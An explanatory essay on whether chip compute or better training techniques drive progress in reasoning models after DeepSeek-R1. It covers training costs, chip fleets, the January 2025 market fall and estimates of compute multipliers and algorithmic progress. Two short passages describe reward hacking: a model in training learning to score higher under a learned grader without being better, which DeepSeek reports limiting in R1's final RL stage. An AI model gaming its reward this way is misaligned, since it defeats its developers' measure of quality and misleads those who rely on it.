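# Whether compute or better techniques drive progress in reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

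## What DeepSeek showed and what is in dispute

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers a question, trying steps, checking them and sometimes starting again. On tests of mathematics, science and programming, R1 came close to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI presented in September 2024. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and published much of the method. It also reported training costs that looked very low compared with the sums people associated with American models.

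Many investors and commentators concluded from DeepSeek-R1 that large fleets of AI chips had lost much of their value. Others concluded the reverse, because a technique that gets more out of each chip makes each chip more useful to own. The dispute often conflates three questions: what made the models better, what it costs to produce one good model, and what a company with many chips can still do that a company with few cannot. The answers can differ, since a given level of ability may become cheap in the same year that the best model becomes more expensive.

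### Compute, and where a reasoning model uses it

Compute is the amount of calculation a job takes. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, or in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip on which AI companies train and run their models, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. GPU-hours are a rougher measure because chips differ in speed. DeepSeek's published figures are for the H800, a weakened version of Nvidia's H100 that Nvidia built for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. A company's chip fleet is all the chips it can use for training, experiments or serving customers.

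Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and the result is called a base model. Developers then often apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on answers it produces itself. In RL, a verifier scores each complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

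A verifier is anything that checks whether an answer is right. For a mathematics problem with a known result, it can be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, and for a programming problem, a set of tests. Essays have no such check. A developer can train a second model to grade them, but the model in training may learn to produce answers that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

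A developer uses all of this compute once per model, while test-time compute is used each time the finished model answers a question. Test-time compute grows when the model reasons for longer, when a user samples several answers to the same question, or when many copies run as agents. A week after R1 appeared, Dean Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that a reasoning model with enough time to generate text gets more answers right and begins to correct its own mistakes.

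### V3, R1-Zero and R1

R1 is built on V3, a model DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In this mixture-of-experts design, a routing component sends each token to a few of the network's many specialised blocks. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Several engineering measures reduced costs. V3 keeps a compressed record of the text it has already processed, which saves memory when it generates text. Part of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. During training, the chips exchange data while they calculate, so they spend little time waiting.

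In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei called V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for strict export controls on chips, so his praise deserves more trust than his reservations. His main reservation was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained most of a year earlier, was still much better at real-world programming.

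DeepSeek next trained the V3 base model by RL alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Fixed rules rewarded an answer for a correct final result, meaning one that matched the reference answer or passed the tests, and for keeping the reasoning and the answer inside the prescribed markers. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The RL algorithm sampled 16 answers to each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

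The best-known result is on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. During training, R1-Zero's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The training run had 10,400 steps, each with 512 attempts at problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both length and accuracy to this change. This is a small example of why compute and technique are hard to separate. A rule that checks a number takes almost no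 compute, but training under it led to long answers, which use chip time both in training and every time somebody uses the model.

Some of the AIME gain could in principle come from memorized solutions. The contest took place before the July 2024 cutoff for V3's training data, and DeepSeek's filter catches only matching strings of words, so paraphrased solutions may have slipped through. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad took place after the cutoff, so it is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, against 43.2% for the ordinary chat version of V3, a gap that is hard to explain by leaked problems.

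R1-Zero made a poor product. Its reasoning was difficult to read, it mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, and it handled everyday requests badly. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, again from the V3 base:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable worked solutions, the "cold-start" data, which DeepSeek drew largely from R1-Zero's own correct answers and had people and models rewrite.
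2. A first round of RL with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which the company sampled many solutions and kept the correct ones; the rest covered writing, translation and similar tasks.
4. A second round of RL, 1,700 steps long, which combined the rules with learned graders for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based graders only in the last 400 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

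Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage of training. The tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates its competitors. They also included IF-Eval, which measures whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
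|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL alone) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

On mathematics and science, the three stages after the cold start mostly recovered ground that the cold start had lost, and R1-Zero still has the best GPQA score of the five versions. The large net gains were in programming contests and usability. R1 was about as good as o1 on mathematics, science and programming-contest problems, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on AIME, 71.5% to 75.7% on GPQA and 2,029 to 2,061 on Codeforces. The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from China.

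In software engineering, R1 improved only modestly on V3, solving 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to having done little RL on such tasks, because running the tests for a real codebase takes so long. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model already had much of the potential for reasoning, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute for RL. The first two are matters of data and technique, but the third requires chips, so their paper does not support the idea that R1 replaced compute with better techniques.

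### What the training cost

DeepSeek published V3's cost when it released the model in December 2024, but didn't publish R1's until September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It calculated both costs by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
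| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
| **Both** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

V3's reported training figures are consistent with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes exactly the 2.664 million GPU-hours listed in the table, or a little less than two months.

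Secondary reports disagree on whether DeepSeek used 512 chips or 648 for R1. The supplement gives the number as "64*8", which is 512, and 648 is probably the same expression with the multiplication sign lost. The training times confirm 512. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80, which on 512 chips makes 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours, and these round to the figures in DeepSeek's table. With 648 chips, R1-Zero alone would have taken about 128,000 GPU-hours, and the total cost would have been about $370,000 instead of the reported $294,000. A Reuters report that CTV News carried has the right number of chips but mentions only the 80 hours, which account for $82,000 of the $294,000. Nearly all the rest was spent on R1-Zero.

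Going from V3 to a model on a par with o1 therefore took about 5% of the combined GPU-hours. Headlines that put R1's cost at $300,000 left out the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* includes both and gives a total of about $6 million, still well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost.

How cheap V3 was to train depends on the comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performs similarly or worse. Meta used eleven times as many hours, on better chips. This is close to a like-for-like comparison because both figures are for training runs. Amodei gives a smaller gap for Anthropic, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

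Larger ratios usually come from comparing different categories of spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million, but he didn't say what the figure covered. Just Security points out that when American executives speak of hundreds of millions, they probably include hardware, salaries and research, none of which is in DeepSeek's table. DeepSeek's saving was between severalfold and elevenfold on the like-for-like figures. Part of it would have come anyway, because the whole field keeps finding compute multipliers, which are techniques that reduce the compute needed for a given performance.

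### What the figures leave out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states, in the same paragraph as the $5.576 million figure, that this sum covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen (2025) refers to hundreds of such experiments. He also wrongly told the committee that the figure leaves out post-training, which the report's table includes at a very small cost.

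During V3's post-training, DeepSeek trained it on reasoning generated by a model from the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training cannot include training that teacher model if that took anything like R1-Zero's 101,000. R1's total is also incomplete, because the team first tested its RL method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, and the table counts only H800 hours. Failed runs are left out too. DeepSeek reports that V3's final run never had to return to an earlier state, but that doesn't cover previous attempts. V3's training text, taken from the web, also included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have benefited slightly from OpenAI's compute.

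Hardware and staff are the largest omissions. A rental price of $2 an hour spreads a chip's cost over its working life. That is a reasonable way to price one run, but a company must first own or rent the whole cluster and pay people to use it. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to press reports that Allen cites.

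Estimates of DeepSeek's later fleet are much higher. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, put it at about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s), plus 10,000 A100s. It estimated server spending at $1.63 billion. Amodei repeats the 50,000 figure but warns that nobody outside DeepSeek can be certain of it, and he guesses that the chips cost around $1 billion. The H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate because selling them to China was illegal. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of them; Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has confirmed only the H800s and A100s that appear in its papers.

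If the estimate is right, V3 was inexpensive to train even though it came from an expensive laboratory, and its 2,048 chips were about 4% of the Hopper fleet. The whole fleet could have supplied V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours in 56 hours if all its chips had been as good as H800s for training and had worked together perfectly. Neither condition holds; Amodei, for example, rates the H20, which makes up more than half of the reported total, as less efficient for training. Amodei's explanation is that the remaining chips go into developing the ideas behind a model and into larger models that are not yet ready. This is plausible, and it describes how his own company works, but DeepSeek has not published how it divides its chips. The evidence shows that 2,048 chips were enough for the final run, but not how many more DeepSeek needed for the research behind it.

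### The market reaction

Technology shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. Nvidia lost about 17% of its value that day, more than $600 billion. Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, attributes the fall to fear that demand for Nvidia's most powerful chips would falter. In March, Allen wrote that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered.

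The timing is odd if news about costs was the cause. The $5.576 million figure for V3 had been public for a month, and the $294,000 figure for R1 would not be public for another eight months. The new development in January was a free app that showed users its chain of thought, which o1 did not. By 27 January it had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Allen and Amodei both think the visible reasoning explains much of the attention. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Its size shows how seriously investors took the possibility that chips had lost value, and the recovery shows that many changed their minds, but neither movement is evidence about what chips can do.

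### The two arguments

Allen attributes to many commentators the claim that R1 proves large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary, and he rejects it. Written out in full, the argument that good models became cheap, so large fleets lose value, needs four premises:

1. DeepSeek made a model about as good as the best available, with little compute.
2. Others can do the same with small fleets, because the methods are public and did not depend on a large fleet in the background.
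3. A large fleet is valuable mainly because its owner can make models that others cannot.
4. Once models of this quality are cheap, buyers will not want so much more quality, or so much more use, that the chips saved find other work.

Both premises are empirical. The first is largely true of the final training runs, although OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, when R1 appeared. The second has evidence on both sides. American university researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's results within weeks, but if the reported 50,000 chips exist, the original discovery took more resources than the reproductions did.

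The third premise is only partly empirical, because it also depends on what one counts as the value of a fleet. Ball rejects it outright. He argues that the benefit of AI comes from serving a model to millions or billions of people, and that compute is like energy in that having more is almost never a disadvantage. The fourth premise is a forecast about demand, and people who argue from R1's low price seldom state it.

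The opposing argument holds that cheaper training makes each chip worth more, so large fleets gain value. Its fullest statement is in Amodei, and it also needs four premises:

1. Performance keeps rising as compute rises, whether the compute goes into pretraining, into RL or into use.
2. A better technique raises the yield of every chip, in large runs as well as small ones.
3. Owners of large fleets can adopt the technique soon after someone discovers it.
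4. The additional performance and use are worth more than the chips they require.

Amodei illustrates the first two with invented round numbers, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A technique that doubles efficiency would then achieve 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million. He argues that companies that want the best model would still spend the old budget, or a larger one, to get a more capable model rather than keep the savings.

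All four premises are empirical. R1 bears most directly on the first, and Amodei reads its low price as a sign of how new RL for reasoning was. He says that in early 2025, raising the RL budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could make a good reasoning model for very little money. He expected this to end quickly as spending on RL rose towards hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The second premise could fail for particular techniques. Some of DeepSeek's best engineering works around the H800's slow connections between chips, so a company whose chips have fast connections has less to gain from it. On the third, Allen reports that American firms were already adapting DeepSeek's methods by March 2025.

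The fourth premise of each argument concerns the same quantity. CSIS invokes Jevons' paradox, the observation that total consumption of a resource tends to rise when its use becomes more efficient. This happens only when demand is responsive enough. Let a technique multiply the useful work of each chip by *m*, so that the price of a unit of work falls to 1/*m* of what it was. If demand has a constant price elasticity *ε*, buyers now want *m^ε* times as much work, and the number of chips they need changes by a factor of

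*m^ε* / *m* = *m^(ε − 1)*.

Greater efficiency raises the demand for chips when the elasticity *ε* is above one and lowers it when *ε* is below one. For *m* = 4, the number of chips doubles if *ε* is 1.5 and halves if *ε* is 0.5. Determining which case holds requires data on sales, prices and spending rather than mathematics test results.

Even a high elasticity would answer only the question of total demand for chips, which is what matters to Nvidia. A laboratory with many chips also cares about its lead over one with few. Suppose, using Amodei's invented numbers again, that one laboratory spends $10 million and another $100 million, and both adopt a technique that makes training ten times as efficient. The small laboratory goes from solving 40% of tasks to 60%, and the large one, if the pattern continues, from 60% to 80%. The lead is still 20 percentage points, but the small laboratory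 can now match what the large one was selling before. Amodei allows for this in a footnote, where he says the case that R1 did no harm is clearer for Nvidia than for AI companies. For those companies, the return on having more chips depends on how much customers will pay for the additional 20% of tasks that only the large laboratory can solve.

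## Compute multipliers and how much progress they explain

Both arguments about R1 treat a better technique as a substitute for chips. How good a substitute it is depends on its compute multiplier. The multiplier may be the same for every training run, or it may be larger for large runs, in which case a company with few chips benefits less from the technique.

### Constant and growing multipliers

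*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute multiplier of a new technique *A′* over an old technique *A* as a function *f(C)* such that training with *A′* on *C*/*f(C)* units of compute gives the same performance as training with *A* on *C* units. If *f*(100) = 4, the new technique does with 25 units what the old one did with 100. Techniques here include the design of the network, the training recipe, and the way a developer divides compute between a larger model and more training text.

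The shape of the scaling curves determines whether *f* is constant. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Some of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest tends to fall as a power of the training compute. Suppose the reducible part is *a*·*C*^(−*α*) under the old technique and *a′*·*C*^(−*α′*) under the new one. Equating the two losses gives

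*f(C)* = (*a*/*a′*)^(1/*α′*) · *C*^(1 − *α*/*α′*).

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier doesn't depend on *C*, and the new technique's curve is parallel to the old one on a chart with logarithmic axes. If the new technique has the larger exponent, its curve is steeper and the multiplier grows with compute.

Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, seems to have a constant multiplier. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common in much larger ones, so *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, classes it as independent of compute. The best candidate for a growing multiplier is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use.

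### Two laboratories and one technique

Suppose a small laboratory has 1 unit of compute, a large one has 10, and both adopt a technique that multiplies the small laboratory's effective compute by 4. Effective compute is the amount a laboratory would have needed to reach the same performance with the old technique, and the table shows it for each laboratory. The last column uses Amodei's invented rule that the share of tasks a model solves rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute.

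| Multiplier (small / large laboratory) | Small laboratory | Large laboratory | Ratio | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technique | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 / 4 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 / 8 | 4 | 80 | 20 | 26 |
| 4 / 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 14 |

With the new technique, the small laboratory reaches a level that used to require four units of compute. This is still below the large laboratory's old level of ten, but another fourfold technique would take it to 16, above that level. The gap between the small laboratory and the large laboratory's current level stays the same if the multiplier is constant, widens if the multiplier grows with scale, and narrows if it shrinks with scale.

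*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), published more than a year before R1, names the two effects in this example. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time, for rich and poor developers alike. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied them to techniques that reduce the amount of training data needed.

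In Pilz and colleagues' model, hardware prices determine how much compute a developer's money buys, and technique determines how much performance that compute yields. Cheaper chips and better techniques therefore both lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance and raise the performance that a given budget buys. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. When a new ability requires a fixed level of performance, the largest investor reaches it first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has reached a higher level of performance.

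This result depends on leaders having room for useful improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further efficiency gave the leaders in that field almost nothing while everyone else caught up. Performance can also reach a practical ceiling, as when a voice-controlled device only has to recognise a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from better accuracy on rare words. In a contest such as algorithmic trading, by contrast, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot, because the profit goes to whoever is ahead. Pilz and colleagues present their curves as conceptual and make no claim about the actual slopes, so their model shows how access can widen while a lead persists, but not how large the lead will be.

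People who concluded from R1 that chips had lost value were mostly describing the access effect, while their opponents were mostly describing the performance effect. The same technique produces both effects, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

### Whether savings go into better models

Amodei writes that every leading AI company regularly finds compute multipliers. Many are small, around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and occasionally one is around 10x. He expects companies to reinvest all the savings in smarter models, limited only by their finances. He thinks people are wrong to picture AI as a product of constant quality that gets cheaper.

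The argument needs more than a high multiplier. Suppose performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so that a technique with a constant multiplier *m* gives a performance of

*k* · ln(*m* · *C*) = *k* · ln *m* + *k* · ln *C*.

The technique adds the same amount, *k* · ln *m*, at every budget, and a tenfold increase in budget still adds *k* · ln 10. A constant multiplier therefore does not make additional chips more productive in units of performance. They become more productive if the technique makes the curve steeper, or if an improvement is worth more money when it starts from a higher level. Amodei relies on the second possibility when he compares a tenfold increase in compute to the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student.

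There is reasonable evidence that more compute still improves models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It also examines three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with several sizes trained by the same recipe. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. The best available models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so ten times the compute was worth around eight months of progress at the frontier. That is a useful lead, but each further gain of the same size requires another tenfold increase in compute.

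So far, companies have also had the money to spend more on training. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million. This is the pattern Amodei describes, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the extra spending, since OpenAI might have raised its budget anyway. Companies also can't keep multiplying their budgets indefinitely.

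Techniques spread less evenly in practice than in the example with two laboratories. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 four years later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new techniques increasingly stay with the leading companies until somebody leaks them, rediscovers them or changes employer. DeepSeek published its techniques, so large American laboratories could adopt them at once, while DeepSeek had to work out theirs for itself. If the large laboratory in the example also has a private technique worth a factor of 2, the ratio of effective compute rises from 10 to 20 even though every multiplier is constant.

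Amodei also uses multipliers to argue that V3 was an ordinary result. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 appeared somewhat less than a year after Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so he expects a model three to four times cheaper, and he allows another factor of 2 because V3 was worse. V3 could therefore be about eight times cheaper than Sonnet and still be "on trend". If Sonnet's training cost of a "few $10M's" means about $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper, which supports his argument.

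Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on the yearly rate, however, and the fourfold figure is his own guess. The published estimate he mentions, 1.68x a year, comes from a 2020 OpenAI study of image classifiers. At that rate, a year of progress and the twofold difference in quality together explain a saving of only 3.4x, which would put V3 ahead of the trend. DeepSeek also compares well with Meta, which released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3. Even at fourfold a year, five months of progress explain a saving of less than twofold, but the saving in GPU-hours was elevenfold. This gap means either that DeepSeek was well ahead of common practice or that Meta was well behind it.

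### How much of past progress was technique

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate the effects of technique and compute. They started with a standard scaling law, in which loss falls as a model gains parameters and training text, and assumed that progress makes each parameter and each token more effective by a constant percentage every year. They fitted the combined equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of newspaper text.

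In their preferred version of the model, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). They extrapolate that better techniques were worth about 22,000 times more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the period for this figure as 2012 to 2023, but it is 2014 to 2023 in the original text. The shorter period fits the arithmetic, because a factor of 22,000 takes about nine and a half years at 7.8 months per halving, the median across the ten best versions of the model.

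Over the same period, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. Multiplying the two factors gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, and compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also attribute 60–95% of the improvement in prediction to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better techniques. The share from better techniques fell over time. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, scale accounts for more than 90% of the improvement.

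The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, since no two models in the data differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000. The statistics can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text. The fit also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that the estimate comes out too low if the developers with the best techniques also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. The error can be large in his simulations.

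Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They trained small transformers with and without particular improvements, including newer activation functions (the simple operations between a network's layers), normalisation, ways of encoding word order, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of the changes each reduced the required compute by less than a factor of 2. The changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9 when combined with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a factor of 21.7, so the effects partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total to about 76, which leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained.

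They then looked at how the gains changed with scale. Reversing four later refinements to the transformer, among them its activation functions and normalisation, left the slope of the scaling curve almost unchanged, so those refinements have a roughly constant multiplier. The curve for LSTMs was clearly flatter. At an easy performance target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less. Extending both curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the following total:

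| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant multiplier | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360** | **100%** |

The balance between model size and data was corrected in 2022. OpenAI researchers had advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that they should increase model size and training text at the same rate. The benefit of this correction also depends on scale, and the two scale-dependent changes together make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, all the progress in technique might amount to only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

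If this is right, the third row of the example with two laboratories describes the past best. The same ideas would have given a developer with a large budget a 1,000-fold gain and a small developer a gain of about 20-fold. Much of what looked like a stream of new techniques would also have been growth in compute, which kept making one old idea more valuable.

But the evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction extrapolates their curve over about five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and reached a total of more than 20,000, compared with 3,360 in the current version. A slightly different LSTM slope changes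 the total considerably, and better settings might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale LSTMs well. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

The study provides little direct evidence about DeepSeek. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 250 times more than the largest run in the study's reconstruction. The study also stops in 2023, before RL for reasoning, and takes its figures for data from other publications.

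Data may be the largest omission. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better training text explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Millidge also attributes part of RL's success to better data, because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some of the problems by chance, which gave RL correct solutions to reinforce. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) tested the contribution of data directly. Patel and Han combined open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data improved on the 2019 data by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe improved on GPT-2's by a factor of 3.7.

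Multiplying these factors would give 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57x a year, which is only about 15x over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because their combined effect on test scores is nearly the sum of their separate effects. But measured in compute saved, the gains overlap heavily, about as much as in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Multiplying published gains will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

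The multiplier from clean data could also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully selected text because it can absorb so little, while a large one can benefit from almost any text. Strict filtering may even harm a large model if it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it dozens of times. A shrinking multiplier would help small laboratories catch up, as in the last row of the example. But this is a conjecture, since Patel and Han's own runs were tiny, and it remains unknown whether the average multiplier grows or shrinks at the scale of V3.

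### How fast techniques improve now

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains a more recent estimate that does not rely on text prediction. Its formula for a model's capability is *k* · ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training compute and *b* stands for the quality of the technique. The three LLaMA generations supply an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

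e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues obtain about 9 if they follow the models with the best technique instead of the most capable ones.

The estimated multiplier is very sensitive to *k*, because if compute does little for capability, technique must explain more of the improvement. The estimate is 4 with the slope from LLaMA 2 and 20 with the slope from LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that the multiplier is constant, because there was too little data to test anything else. Taken at face value, the result implies that technique added about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the frontier gained each year, or slightly more than half, but the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

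The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much higher figure in December 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of capability levels and, for each one, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell. The subjectively weighted average of the lines is a fall of about 60× a year, or a halving every two months, and the median is 16× a year. Each line has few models, and one gives an absurd 30,000× a year.

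This measures the access effect. Developers who repeat an existing achievement know that it is possible, can read about it, and can often train on the output of the model that got there first. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, readers objected that newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks or may have seen the questions, and that many of them gain from reasoning. The reply was that reasoning is a technique like any other. That is fair for training, but longer reasoning also shifts some of the compute from training to use.

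Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 paper and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI and settled on about 10x a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. At 10x a year, the techniques of V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2 from six years earlier, but the two models do not look that different. Better data and scale-dependent techniques might explain the discrepancy, but he is not convinced that they are enough.

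The last column of the table below shows how long it takes, at each central estimate, for the compute needed to reach a given performance to fall to a tenth. The calculation assumes a constant multiplier and equal access to techniques.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Factor per year | Range | Months to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Open recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 61 |
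| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | not given | 37 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 | 28 |
| Amodei | Informal guess, January 2025 | 4 | not given | 20 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark capability of the best models | 6 | 1–50 | 15 |
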